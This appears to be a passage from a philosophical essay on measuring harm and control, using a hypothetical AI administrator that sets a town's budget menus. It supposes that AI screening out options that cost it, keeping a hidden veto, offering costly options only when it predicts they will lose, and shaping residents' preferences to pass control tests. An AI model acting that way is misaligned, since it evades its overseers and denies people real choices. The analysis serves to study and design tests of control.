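Another approach is to state the baseline explicitly, as two groups of computer scientists did in 2022 when they proposed formal definitions of harm for automated systems.

Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what a system did with a default action. The default might be giving a placebo, or following standard clinical policy. Once we know what the system did and how it turned out, the harm is:

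Σ P(y\* would have happened under the default) × max{0, U(y\*) − U(what happened)}

The sum covers every outcome y\* that the default might have produced. U is the value of an outcome to the person affected, and the probability is conditional on what actually happened. The "max" limits the sum to cases where the person would have done better under the default.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate. Compared with no treatment, however, treatment 1 harms nobody, while treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, because half of the people it kills would have lived without it. The definition captures a reason doctors have for preferring treatment 1 that isn't reflected in survival rates alone.

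The result depends heavily on the default. Suppose a hospital's standard policy is treatment 2, and a patient's response to one treatment is independent of their response to the other. Treatment 1 now harms the 16% of patients who die on it but would have lived on treatment 2. Treatment 2 harms nobody, because it is the default. This reverses the earlier verdict, although both treatments have the same effects on patients as before.

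Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object to defining harm by comparison with a default action, roughly because a system that takes the default action could then never cause harm. They imagine a doctor who prescribes the recommended drug to a patient with a very rare allergy, causing a reaction far worse than the illness. The doctor did nothing wrong but surely harmed the patient, and a definition that uses the clinical guidelines as its default can't count this as harm.

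Beckers and colleagues use a default utility, which is a level of wellbeing. On their definition, an act harms someone if the person ends up below that level and if the act, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one. Whether a diner harms a waiter by leaving no tip then depends on whether the waiter could expect one, so the answer may be yes in the United States and no in much of Europe. They give no general rule for setting the level, and they regard this flexibility as an advantage because it lets people see what they are disagreeing about.

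One of their examples shows how much that disagreement can matter. A hospital uses an AI system to read brain scans and recommend surgery. The system is more accurate than human doctors overall, but it misses an operable tumour and the patient dies. Both sides agree that the patient would probably have lived if a person had made the diagnosis. The hospital might reply that using the system is the best policy, so one should compare the death only with outcomes possible under that policy. The hospital would then clear itself by choosing a contrast class that excludes diagnosis by a human, which is the alternative that matters to the family.

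The hospital's argument has some merit. Switching back to human doctors would presumably cause more deaths than it prevented, and a hospital shouldn't have to apologise for a good policy every time it fails. But whether the policy was justified is a separate question from whether this patient would have lived without it, and the hospital's choice of comparison lets it answer the first while appearing to answer the second.

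A manufacturer can get a similar result by listing fewer actions. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds. Its designers assume that a driver needs 10 seconds to take over, so it steers into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob. The manufacturer's model contains two actions, hitting the fence and doing nothing, and doing nothing would have injured him more severely. Bob adds a third action, alerting him, and says he would then have swerved round the obstacle unhurt. Beckers and colleagues reserve the term "strict harm" for cases in which the alternative would not have been worse. With only the manufacturer's two actions, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. If Bob's action is added and he is right about his driving, the car also strictly harmed him.

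### What was feasible

Bob's complaint suggests comparing what happened with everything that could have been done. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Contrastivism* explains why a shorter list can be dangerous. Suppose what you ought to do depends on a set of alternatives, and the set contains only burning down your neighbour's house while she is out and burning it down while she is in it. Then you ought to burn it down while she is out. That conclusion is tolerable only as a comparison between those two options, since you could also have taken her some cookies. One way to avoid such results is to use an exhaustive set that contains every option open to the person.

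Comparing a decision with the best feasible alternative is the most demanding test for a menu-setter, because leaving a plan off the menu doesn't remove it from the comparison. The test can be too demanding, since almost any decision looks bad beside the best one possible. Often we only want to know whether a choice is better than some lesser alternative. Taking the bus to work is better than driving, even if cycling would be better still. "Feasible" also needs limits, because the town might be able to afford a second hospital wing if it closed its schools, and someone has to decide whether that counts.

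The town's screened menu, which offered plans A, C, E and H, shows how much these approaches can differ. Residents chose C, which was worth 52 to them. The conditions in the first column are invented.

| Basis of the comparison | What the result is compared with | Residents' loss |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful conduct, if every menu must include a plan that costs the AI something | The same menu with F or G added | At least 23 |
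| What is normal, if the AI has screened its menus for years | Another screened menu with C on it | 0 |
| Default action, if the default is the AI's standard menu | The same menu | 0 |
| Default utility, if the town was entitled to something as good as a hospital wing | An outcome worth 75 | 23 |
| Everything feasible | A menu with G on it | 38 |

The first loss is "at least 23" because of Broadbent's rule. The administrator could have met its duty by offering the hospital wing, worth 75, so residents can't demand a comparison with the return of the land, worth 90. Both rows with a zero use the AI's own past conduct as the baseline. Some tests of AI systems use being switched off as the default action, which the system at least can't redefine by habit.

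### Who picks the comparison

If the result can be anything from 0 to 38, whoever picks the comparison has considerable power. This leads to a general objection to counterfactual tests of control. Suppose the town wants to know whether its residents control the budget. If the administrator picks the comparison, it can choose one that it passes. If the residents pick, we can ask whether they controlled that choice, which depends on what other comparisons they might have picked and who told them about those. Testing that requires another comparison, which someone must also pick, and so on. At every stage, whoever picks holds some of the control that the test was meant to measure.

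I think the objection is right about power but proves less than it seems to. As with the railway switch, picking a comparison doesn't change what would have happened, but it does determine the verdict. That power matters a great deal if the verdict decides whether the AI keeps its job or whether anyone inspects its menus, and hardly at all if nobody acts on it. So the regress shows that people also need to control any test that has consequences, but it doesn't show that there are no facts about control.

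One reply is to fix the rule publicly and in advance. Neither the hospital nor the family could then wait for a patient to die before deciding which alternatives were relevant, because a rule like Broadbent's restricts the accuser as well as the accused. An AI would still adapt to the rule. If every menu had to include a plan that required the AI to give something up, the administrator would add the hospital wing, which requires it to give up 4, rather than the return of the land, which requires it to give up 8. But the town would get a result worth 75 instead of 52, so the rule would help even though the AI had given up as little as it could.

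Rules also leave some discretion. Broadbent considers the objection that Richard could have avoided swerving by having a stroke five seconds earlier. He excludes such "gratuitous" departures from the facts. He admits that the exclusion is hard to define, but thinks we can easily recognize these departures in practice. He is probably right about car accidents, but it would be harder to say whether returning an AI's land was a gratuitous departure from the town's usual business. Someone also has to write the rule, and if the town asks the administrator to draft it, the same problem returns.

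Another reply is to give the choice to an independent tester, much as courts give it to a judge. The judge decides the verdict but doesn't get to keep the land, which removes the most obvious motive for choosing badly. This doesn't guarantee good judgement, though. The participants in Güver and Kneer's experiments had nothing to gain from the festival, and a missing green cap still affected their view of who had caused the fire. A tester also needs to know what the alternatives were. If the only source is the administrator's list of feasible plans, an honest tester may just certify the administrator's own selection.

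I think the most promising reply is to report several comparisons together. A report on the screened menu could say that residents did 42 better than the worst plan they were offered and 38 worse than the best feasible plan. Both statements are true, and neither replaces the other. Güver and Kneer's side-by-side experiment gives some reason to expect this to help, since people largely stopped reacting to irrelevant rules once they saw both versions. The experiment tested judgements about a fire, not menus, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

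The town could go further and publish what each plan would have led to, so that anyone could make their own comparison. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who think "ought" depends on the alternatives do something similar. They start from one ranking of the options that stays the same in every context, and use it to derive the verdict for each set of alternatives.

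In a long report, an administrator could hide the 38 among dozens of flattering comparisons with car parks. A long report also doesn't give a council the yes or no it needs when deciding whether to replace the administrator. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues that no way of determining the relevant contrast class is correct, and that we should suspend judgement on claims that don't state their alternatives. That is good advice for describing how much control residents have, but not for deciding whether a regulation applies.

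The replies work better together. A public rule could require every report to contain a few specific comparisons, including one with the best feasible plan, and specify which of them determines what happens next. An independent tester could check the figures, and anyone affected could add a comparison, though nobody could remove one. People would still argue about the rule, but the administrator could no longer improve its result by leaving out an alternative, unless nobody else knew about it.

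## Options that differ too little to matter

A menu is narrow when its options lead to outcomes that differ little in what people care about. The town's plans A to D, for example, were four versions of the same park. That menu and the screened one both left residents 38 points below the best feasible plan, so we can't tell from the size of the loss whether a menu is narrow. We need to know how much the vote could have changed the outcome.

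### Counting the options

The easiest thing to measure is the number of options, and the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu produced a well-known argument for doing so. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, started from three conditions, or axioms, for ranking menus by how much freedom they offer:

- **No-choice indifference.** All menus with a single option offer the same freedom.
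- **Strict monotonicity.** Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- **Independence.** Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing an option they share, doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

Each axiom looks harmless, but Pattanaik and Xu proved that only one consistent ranking satisfies all three, which is to count the options.

The town's menus show why. By no-choice indifference, a menu with only plan A (a park) ties with a menu with only plan F (the hospital wing). If we add B, C and D to both, independence preserves the tie, so the narrow menu (A, B, C and D) ties with a menu of F, B, C and D. In the same way, we can swap B for G (the return of the land) and D for H (nothing), which gives us the open menu, still tied with the narrow one.

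Suppose the administrator then adds a fifth version of the park. That version and A together offer more freedom than A alone, and this remains true when we add B, C and D to both menus. Five nearly identical parks therefore offer more freedom than a menu that includes a hospital wing and the return of the land.

Anyone who finds this absurd has to reject at least one axiom. In *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, Foster (2010) weakens the axioms to find which one is responsible. If adding an option may leave freedom unchanged, the only new ranking allowed is one on which all menus tie. If removing an option that two menus share may also change how they rank, we can count options up to some limit and ignore the rest. None of these rankings depends on what the options are, so Foster blames no-choice indifference, the axiom that all single-option menus offer equal freedom. When we know what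 people prefer, it seems wrong to treat a good single option and a terrible one as equal.

For a test of control, however, no-choice indifference looks right. Residents who can only have a hospital wing control the outcome no more than residents who can only have a car park. Independence is the axiom to reject. Suppose one town can only have A and another can only have F, and we add B to both menus. The first town can now choose its trees, while the second can choose between a park and a hospital wing. The gap between the best and worst options rises from 0 to 1 in the first town and from 0 to 24 in the second, so the two menus should no longer be ranked equal.

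Foster thinks it is fundamental to freedom that adding the same option to two menus can't change how the two rank. That is plausible if we want to know how good people's opportunities are, but how much a choice settles depends on how each option compares with the others.

In 2000, Pattanaik and Xu themselves proposed sorting the options into groups of similar ones and counting the groups. On this rule, the narrow menu scores 1, the screened menu 3 and the open menu 4. Lahiri's *On Diversity and Freedom of Choice* (2001) shows that the rule can keep no-choice indifference if we replace the other two axioms with versions that refer to similarity. The rule is a clear improvement, but it still treats any two options as either similar or not. A hospital wing and a slightly larger wing might count as one option or two, depending on how similar someone thinks options must be to belong in the same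 group.

### Value, variety and what people might want

In *Welfare, Freedom and Social Choice* (1990), a reply to Pattanaik and Xu, the economist Amartya Sen objected to measuring freedom without considering the value of the options. In one of his examples, one person chooses among options that are bad, awful and gruesome, while another chooses among options that are good, excellent and superb. It would be odd to say that they are equally free. Sen thinks freedom depends on whether people can live in ways they have reason to value.

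The simplest way to include value is to judge each menu by its best option, but this ignores whether residents have anything to choose between. The open menu scores 90 and the other two score 52, but a menu containing only plan C would also score 52. Foster makes the same point with Jill, a graduate who wants to be a civil engineer. If we look only at her best option, it makes no difference whether she picked engineering from many careers or had no other career open to her. Using the number of options to break ties would put the narrow menu above C alone, but it wouldn't separate the narrow menu from the screened one, because each has four options and a best value of 52.

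Measures of diversity do separate them. Economists developed these measures partly for conservation, where people must decide which species to save. Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, assign a value to each attribute and add up the values of all the attributes that at least one member of the set has:

diversity = Σ (value of each attribute that appears at least once)

Suppose that being a park, a hospital wing, a car park, a return of land or a decision to spend nothing is worth 10, and that each selection of trees is worth 1. The narrow menu has one purpose and four selections of trees, so it scores 14. The result changes if the trees matter as much as the purpose:

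| Value of each tree selection | Narrow | Screened | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 32 | 41 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

With trees at 1, the measure ranks the menus as we would expect, although the administrator could match the open menu by offering 31 versions of the park. With trees at 10, all three menus tie, as they do when we count options.

Martin Weitzman's earlier measure arranges items in a hierarchy, like a family tree of species. Nehring and Puppe (2003) discuss it as a case where diversity can be calculated step by step from the differences between pairs of items. The four parks would sit close together on a single branch, so each would add little to the others. Someone must still decide how long the branches are. A diverse set of options also isn't necessarily valuable, since five useless plans with different purposes would score very well.

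In 1982, Peter Jones and Robert Sugden instead proposed counting an option only if a reasonable person might want it. This excludes useless plans, however varied they are. Sugden returned to how to measure opportunity in *The Metric of Opportunity* (1998), when more people were arguing that we should judge social arrangements by the options they leave people, not only by how well they satisfy preferences.

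Foster examines a related idea, in which people don't yet know which of several preferences they will have. One menu offers at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good as the other's under every preference. This explains why an option that nobody chooses can still be valuable. For example, residents who expect to want a park might discover next year that they need a hospital.

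It is hard to decide which preferences to include. If we include only one, we are again judging menus by their best option. If we include every logically possible preference, one menu ranks above another only when it contains all the other's options and more, and the version of the approach that ranks every menu reduces to counting options. Even one unusual preference can change the ranking. If one resident might care only about D's trees, the open menu no longer ranks above the narrow one, because only the narrow menu contains D.

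Kenneth Arrow suggested giving each preference a probability, so that eccentric preferences would have little weight. Someone would have to supply the probabilities, and if every possible preference is equally likely, this approach can also reduce to counting options.

### An adequate range

The philosopher Joseph Raz asked what people need to lead autonomous lives. Davradou and Wood (2000), in *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics*, list his three conditions as appropriate mental abilities, independence and an adequate range of options. Raz used two imaginary people to explain what "adequate" means.

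Raz thought that people are not autonomous if their choices are all trivial or all about survival, and he gave an example of each. The Man in the Pit has fallen into a hole and can't get out or call for help. He has enough food to live on, but he can only decide things like when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear. The Hounded Woman shares a desert island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her. Every decision she makes could save or end her life, and she has no time to think about anything else.

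Residents with a narrow menu are in much the same position as the Man in the Pit, at least when it comes to the surplus. They can make several decisions, but none matters much. Raz also observed that choosing among hundreds of identical houses is hardly a choice, compared with choosing between a flat in town and a house in the suburbs.

The Hounded Woman shows why control should not be measured only by how much is at stake. She might live or be eaten, so the gap between her best and worst outcomes is enormous. An administrator could put the town in a similar position by offering one decent plan and three disastrous ones. The vote would matter a great deal, but only because residents had to avoid the disasters.

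Raz's critics disagree with him about whether bad options count. He thought that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something good, so losing a bad option does not reduce autonomy's value. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* argues that this is too strong. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, thinks that some people may need access to immoral options to have an adequate range. He would also ask whether a range is optimal, not merely adequate. That would be a harder standard for an administrator to meet, since an adequate range may still leave out a much better option.

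### The intervener who does nothing

Philosophers of free will have argued about very small alternatives since 1969, when Harry Frankfurt attacked the principle that people are morally responsible for what they do only if they could have done otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) gives John Martin Fischer's version of his example. A neurosurgeon named Black has secretly put a device in Jones's brain. If Jones shows any inclination to vote for the Democrat, the device will make him decide to vote for the Republican. Jones decides on his own to vote for the Republican, so the device does nothing. He couldn't have voted differently, but he seems just as responsible for his vote as he would be without the device.

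Defenders of the principle reply that Jones did have an alternative. He couldn't avoid voting for the Republican, but he could have avoided doing so on his own, because a different inclination would have activated the device. Fischer calls these remaining alternatives "flickers of freedom" and thinks they are too weak to explain why Jones is responsible. In *The Frankfurt-Style Cases*, Fischer (2012) describes a version in which Black can predict Jones's vote from which eyebrow he raises. Jones's only alternative is an involuntary twitch of the other eyebrow.

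Fischer therefore requires alternatives to be robust, which means at least that the person would be acting freely in them. Derk Pereboom requires, more specifically, that the person could have voluntarily acted or held back and been blameless as a result, and that they had some awareness of this.

Justin Capes and Philip Swenson accept Fischer's requirement but argue that Jones meets it. They imagine Marla, who is wondering whether to go to a party. At a given moment she hasn't decided to go, and this omission is free even though she never chose it. They think Jones could have freely omitted to decide on his own in the same way. Robinson (2019) also defends the flicker reply in *Robust Flickers of Freedom*, and has elsewhere compared Jones's omission to staying at a bus stop when the bus arrives.

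Cyr, in *The Robustness Requirement on Alternative Possibilities*, answers that Marla knows what she is leaving undone, whereas Jones has never heard of the device. His real options were to decide on his own or to be forced, and he could not have considered the second. Cyr also considers a weaker requirement, that an alternative need only let Jones avoid responsibility. But people found the original principle attractive because they thought control meant being able to choose between things one could freely do. An alternative in which Black takes over doesn't give Jones that kind of control.

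Another objection concerns how Black knows when to intervene. If an early sign guarantees how Jones will vote, those who think determinism rules out responsibility will deny that he is responsible. If it doesn't, Jones could still have chosen the Democrat, which is a much more substantial alternative than a flicker. Fischer first defends only the weaker claim that even if Jones isn't responsible, the reason isn't that he lacked alternatives.

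Frankfurt may be right about responsibility, but it doesn't follow that people can control an outcome without alternatives. Fischer distinguishes guidance control, which doesn't require alternatives, from regulative control, which does. The Stanford Encyclopedia repeats an example in which Sally is learning to drive in a car with dual controls. She steers right, and her instructor would have turned the car right if she had tried to go anywhere else. Sally guides the car, and we can praise her for a smooth turn. But she lacks regulative control because she couldn't have made the car go left, even if her passenger needed to go that way.

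Counterfactual tests of control check for regulative control, the power to bring about a different outcome. The administrator therefore can't defend the narrow set of options by pointing out that residents sincerely wanted a park. Residents may well be responsible for voting for one, but they couldn't have had anything else.

The robustness requirement carries over to tests of control, but it needs an addition. Residents who vote for plan B on the narrow menu act freely, know what they are voting for and get it. They aren't puppets in the alternative, as Jones would be. But plans B and C differ very little. Michael McKenna's version of the requirement comes closer to what is needed, because it requires alternatives to be morally significant as well as within the person's control. A test of control could require that people be able to bring the alternative about knowingly, and that it differ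 enough to matter to them. A hospital wing that appeared on the ballot only as a code number would fail the first condition because residents wouldn't know they were voting for it, and another park would fail the second because it would change so little.

### Measuring the spread

To say how much is enough, we can compare the range of values on the menu with the range that was feasible:

spread = (best on menu − worst on menu) ÷ (best feasible − worst feasible)

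The narrow menu's spread is (52 − 49) ÷ (90 − 10), or 3.75%. The screened menu's is 52.5%, and the open menu's is 100%. Adding more versions of the park wouldn't help the administrator unless residents valued some of them much more or much less than the existing ones.

A bad option would help, however. If the administrator replaced D with H, which gives the town nothing, the narrow menu's spread would jump from 3.75% to 52.5%, although residents would still have only parks worth voting for. Jones and Sugden's idea suggests a remedy, which is to remove the plans that no reasonable resident would want before calculating the spread. We should remove them from the feasible set as well, so that the scale stays consistent:

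| Plans removed | Narrow | Screened | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.75% | 52.5% | 100% |
| H (nothing) | 5% | 37% | 63% |
| H and E (the car park) | 7% | 5% | 93% |

Only two parks are left on the screened menu in the last row, so it is narrower than the narrow menu. Much therefore depends on whether a reasonable resident might want a car park.

The scale also depends on its end points. Suppose the town could spend the surplus on poisoning its own reservoir, which residents value at −1,000. Including this plan increases the feasible range from 80 to 1,090, and even the open menu's spread falls to about 7%. An administrator accused of offering a narrow menu could then reply that every sensible menu is narrow. Removing plans that nobody could reasonably want solves this problem too, and reporting the gap in points beside the percentage would make the trick easier to notice.

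### When the trees matter

All these figures use the residents' values, which seems right if we want to know how much control the residents have. But the figures in the town's table are averages, which can hide strong opposing preferences. Suppose half the residents value plan A at 80 and plan B at 22, perhaps because B's trees give them hay fever, while the other half value A at 20 and B at 80. The averages are 50 and 51, as in the table. The choice between A and B appears to be worth 1 point, yet it is worth 58 points to one half of the town and 60 to the other. To avoid this mistake, we could calculate each resident's gap before averaging, which gives 59.

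Residents might also agree that the trees matter a great deal. If one version of the park preserved an orchard their grandparents planted and another cut it down, they might value the first at 85 and the second at 15. A menu with both would have a gap of 70 points, or 87.5% of the feasible range, so it wouldn't be narrow even though every option was a park. An outsider who called the choice trivial would be wrong about what the town cared about. The residents still wouldn't control whether they got a park, because they couldn't choose a hospital wing.

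This makes the test easier to manipulate. An administrator that wanted to keep offering parks could campaign on the importance of trees, without lying, and the spread of its menus would rise as residents came to agree. People may also come to care more about whatever they are allowed to decide, so a town that had voted on trees for ten years might report strong feelings about them without any campaign.

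The town could reduce the problem by asking residents what they value before the administrator publishes a menu, and by asking about all feasible plans, including those that won't be on the menu. Someone other than the administrator should write the questions. A survey with one question about hospitals and twenty about trees would produce a detailed scale for trees and a very rough one for everything else.

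## Options the menu-setter does not mind

A menu is screened when the setter has removed every option it objects to. To recognise a screened menu, we need to know how bad each option would be for the setter. Even a perfect survey of what residents value would not be enough, because it would leave out what the administrator wants.

The town's screened menu of A, C, E and H (two parks, a car park and nothing) contains only plans that leave the AI no worse off, but it isn't narrow, because residents value a park far more than nothing. Suppose the administrator instead offers two versions of the hospital wing, one with a brick front worth 75 and one with a glass front worth 76. This menu is very narrow, but it isn't screened, because either version would leave the AI 4 worse off and it would rather build neither.

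| | Options differ little | Options differ a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing on the menu costs the AI anything** | A, B, C, D | A, C, E, H |
| **Something on the menu costs the AI** | Two hospital wings | C, F, G, H |

An AI might object only to larger costs. Residents could then have the hospital wing but not the return of the land, and they couldn't raise the cost limit by voting differently.

### The hidden veto

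An administrator that accepts everything on the menu can safely leave the vote alone. The simple test will then say that residents are in control, although the administrator has a veto:

1. Residents' votes decide which of the offered plans happens.
2. The administrator offers a plan only if it accepts that plan.
3. If residents had wanted a plan that the administrator rejects, it still wouldn't have offered that plan.
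4. So no plan that the administrator rejects can happen, whatever residents want.
5. The simple test changes only the vote among the offered plans, all of which the administrator accepts. It therefore never reaches a case in which the veto would matter.

The simple test correctly confirms the first premise, but the argument depends mostly on the third. Suppose the administrator left out the return of the land only because nobody had ever shown any interest in it, and would have added it on request. The menu would look the same, but there would be no veto. We can't find a veto by reading the menu because a veto, like the device in Jones's brain, makes no visible difference while people want what its holder wants.

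To find it, we need a menu-level test, in which we ask of each feasible plan whether the administrator would have offered it if residents had wanted it. An AI administrator that rejects anything against its own interests would have offered the parks, the car park and doing nothing, but not the hospital wing or the land.

Even the open menu can fail this test. Suppose the AI predicts votes well, and offers the return of the land only in years when it is sure that residents will choose a park. The menu of C, F, G and H then covers the whole feasible range, including the plan that is worst for the AI, but the AI would have left that plan out if residents had wanted the land back.

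"Offered" has to mean more than printed on the ballot. In *Domination and Subordination*, the political philosopher Philip Pettit (2026) says that someone can interfere with a choice by removing an option, replacing it with another, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Someone can remove an option by force or by something like agenda-setting, and attaching a penalty to an option counts as replacing it. An administrator that listed the return of the land but falsely called it a flood risk would therefore be interfering, as would one that promised to close the library if the plan won. A plan should pass the menu-level test only if residents would have seen it accurately described and free of new penalties.

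### Wanting only what is on offer

The administrator might reply that residents wanted a park and got one, so it hasn't stopped anybody from doing anything. Thomas Hobbes's definition of a free man as one who "is not hindered to do what he has a will to" supports this reply. Pettit (2009) points out in *The Open-Doors Model of Freedom* that, on this definition, an obstacle to something you don't want to do leaves your choice free. Isaiah Berlin, the best-known modern defender of freedom as the absence of interference, admired Hobbes but thought that people's freedom depends on how many doors are open to them, how open the doors are and where they lead. On Berlin's view, a locked door makes people less free even if nobody is trying to get through it.

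Pettit argued in 2011 that anyone who prefers Berlin's picture of freedom to Hobbes's should go further than Berlin. If only the doors people want to use mattered, a prisoner could become free by ceasing to want to leave. Pettit finds that absurd, so he thinks the other doors must matter too. But if open doors were enough, people could become free by charming a doorkeeper who decides which doors to open. Pettit finds this just as absurd. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) quotes him as saying that people can't free themselves "by cozying up to the powerful and keeping them sweet". Pettit concludes that people are free only if no doorkeeper can shut the doors at will.

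Adapted wants are also a practical problem for the town. If residents grew so used to parks that they valued plan C above the return of the land, the 38 points they lose under the screened menu would disappear even though the menu hadn't changed. In a yearly satisfaction survey, this would look like an improvement. The menu-level test avoids this problem because its premise is that residents want the land back, whatever they want now.

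A change of taste isn't always suspicious, since people sometimes just come to like parks. One way to check is to put the return of the land on the ballot, describe it properly and see whether residents still choose C. If they do, the veto hasn't kept them from getting what they want this year, although it would still block them if they changed their minds.

### Power that nobody uses

Pettit himself understands freedom as non-domination, and philosophers who hold this view call themselves republicans, after the Roman republic. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes his 1996 definition, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere "with impunity and at will" in certain of the other's choices. The usual example is a slave whose kind master lets him do whatever he likes. Nobody interferes with the slave, but he acts only with the master's permission. Pettit also describes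 an employer who could fire workers for their political opinions but lets them speak freely at election time.

Someone can also restrict a person's choices without dominating them. In an example of Pettit's that Simpson retells, a man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes the friend promise to return it only after 24 hours' notice. The friend doesn't dominate him, because the man set the terms. If the friend kept the key out of concern for the man's health but without his agreement, that would be domination.

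Non-domination is a stricter standard than the menu-level test. For example, three administrators might each publish the menu A, C, E and H in a year when residents want a park. The first would never offer the return of the land. The second would offer it if residents wanted it, but only by choice, and nobody could overrule a refusal. The third must offer any feasible plan that residents request, and residents can enforce that rule.

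| Administrator | Simple test | Menu-level test | Does it dominate residents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would refuse | Passes | Fails | Yes |
| Would offer the plan by choice | Passes | Passes | Yes |
| Must offer the plan | Passes | Passes | No |

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, thinks the second kind of administrator should worry us. He considers a superintelligent AI that asks people what they want and then does it. In his view this wouldn't make them free, because they couldn't stop the AI if they disagreed with something it did. They would be like the pets of a kind owner, with good reason to pander to the AI in case it changed its mind.

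The third kind can turn into the second without any change in the rules. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that a formal right to override an AI isn't enough if people can't use it in practice. Central banks can be independent without dominating anyone partly because legislators can change a bank's mandate and occasionally do. If residents couldn't tell whether the administrator was right to call a plan infeasible, they couldn't enforce a rule about feasible plans.

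Pettit's main concern is with basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and managing one's own affairs, and he doesn't think that every power of interference is seriously objectionable. A town's budget isn't one of these individual liberties, so the relevant part of his theory is about government. According to Simpson, Pettit holds that a state doesn't dominate its citizens if they share equally in controlling it and are disposed to resist when it stops responding to them. By that standard, residents need some control over how the administrator writes its menus, but no single resident is entitled to dictate them.

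### Likely refusals and merely possible ones

Liberals such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think that the probability of interference already captures what is bad about domination. Carter and Shnayderman (2018) set out this view in *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”*. On this view, a person is less free to do something the more likely it is that others would prevent it if the person tried.

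The hidden veto is as objectionable on this view as on Pettit's. Even if residents never ask for the land back, their freedom to get it depends on how likely a refusal would be if they did ask. The first administrator would certainly refuse, so they aren't free to get the land back at all. The two views differ on the second administrator. If there is a 1% chance that it would refuse, Carter and Kramer would say that residents are almost entirely free to choose the land, while Pettit would say that they still depend on its permission.

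Carter and Kramer can also explain what is wrong with having to charm a doorkeeper. They count the combinations of things a person can do, as well as the things themselves. Suppose the administrator offers the hospital wing only in years when residents have given it more land for its computers, a loss to them of 20 points. Residents can then have the wing or keep the land, but not both, and the wing is worth 55 to them, only 3 more than plan C. A menu-level test that considered one plan at a time might miss this, since residents who wanted the wing could get it. The test should also cover combinations, such as having the wing without giving up the land.

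Liberals also have an answer to the example of the kind master. A real master might sell the slave, or die and leave him to someone crueller, so the slave is much more likely than a free person to suffer interference later. He would be virtually as free as anyone else only if all such changes were extremely unlikely, a scenario Carter and Shnayderman call "mind-bogglingly unrealistic". Similarly, an AI administrator's developer might retrain it or replace it with a new version. Goldwater defends the liberal view differently, arguing that the supposed cases of unfreedom without interference involve actual interference, and that government regulation restricts people but can protect them from worse restrictions.

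The probability view seems right about how worried residents should be. A 1% chance of refusal is much better than a 50% chance, and a standard that treats them the same misses that difference. But the probability is hard to estimate, because the AI may never have faced the situation in question. Finding out whether anyone could overrule a refusal is usually easier, and the town can do that before it hands over the job.

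### Whether anyone could meet the standard

Simpson argues that nobody can be free in Pettit's sense. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could together interfere with him, though none could alone. If one master wants to interfere and the other two are kind, the slave clearly depends on the goodwill of those two. Simpson thinks the slave still depends on the masters' goodwill if all three are kind. Interference would then take two changes of heart instead of one, but Pettit holds that it doesn't matter how improbable interference is.

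Anyone who lives among other people is in much the same position. One of Simpson's examples is a Dalit, a member of the group once called "untouchable", who draws water from a village well that caste rules forbade him to use. His neighbours used to attack people for this, but they now reject the caste system. He is safe only because they changed their minds, and they could change them again. The government cannot remove this danger. Pettit says that citizens control the government because they could resist it together, but if they can do that, they can also band together against any one of their neighbours.

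Niko Kolodny, another critic, suggested a test that might have helped Pettit. We imagine that one agent wants to interfere, hold everyone else's wishes fixed, and see whether the interference happens. None of the three kind masters would count as dominating the slave, because each would need a partner to interfere. Simpson replies that this test leaves out powers that people share. Three officials who must turn their keys at the same moment to launch a nuclear strike have the power to launch it together, although none has it alone. Kolodny agrees that Pettit's standard is impossible to meet. In a passage that Pettit quotes, Kolodny says you would plausibly suffer interference if everyone else's will turned against you.

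Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, reject Simpson's argument, and Pettit's 2026 paper develops the reply. It argues that an agent who can interfere with people dominates them, but the mere possibility that such an agent might come to exist is only a risk, which should worry people in proportion to its probability. Pettit adds that people can't dominate anyone with a power they don't know they have. The customers in a café may all be hostile racists, but they dominate a newcomer as a group only if each knows the others would back them up.

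Whoever is right about mobs, the objection doesn't help the town's administrator, which already exists, already writes the menus, and needs no accomplices. But Simpson believes that freedom always depends partly on other people's virtue. If he is right, we can't dismiss a well-meaning AI's good character as irrelevant, as Sparrow comes close to doing. Even so, this dependence is more dangerous when only one agent has to change its mind than when a whole village does.

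Kolodny also thinks that Pettit has misidentified the problem. *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (Kolodny 2025) describes the idea of domination as an unstable mixture of two concerns, protection from invasion and social hierarchy. Kolodny would separate them and object to being another person's inferior. But he holds that only natural individuals can be superior or inferior to one another. His account of hierarchy would therefore give residents no complaint against the AI itself, though they might have one against people who used it to gain power over them.

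List and Valentini take a middle position in *Freedom as independence* (2016). In *Understanding freedom as independence* (2016), they define someone's freedom to do something as "the robust absence of relevant constraints" on their ability to do it. "Robust" means that the constraints are absent from a range of nearby possible situations as well as the actual one. List and Valentini agree with Pettit that a merely possible constraint can make people unfree. Unlike him, they count constraints whether or not they are arbitrary, so a law that citizens control restricts freedom just as a master does, even if only the law is justified.

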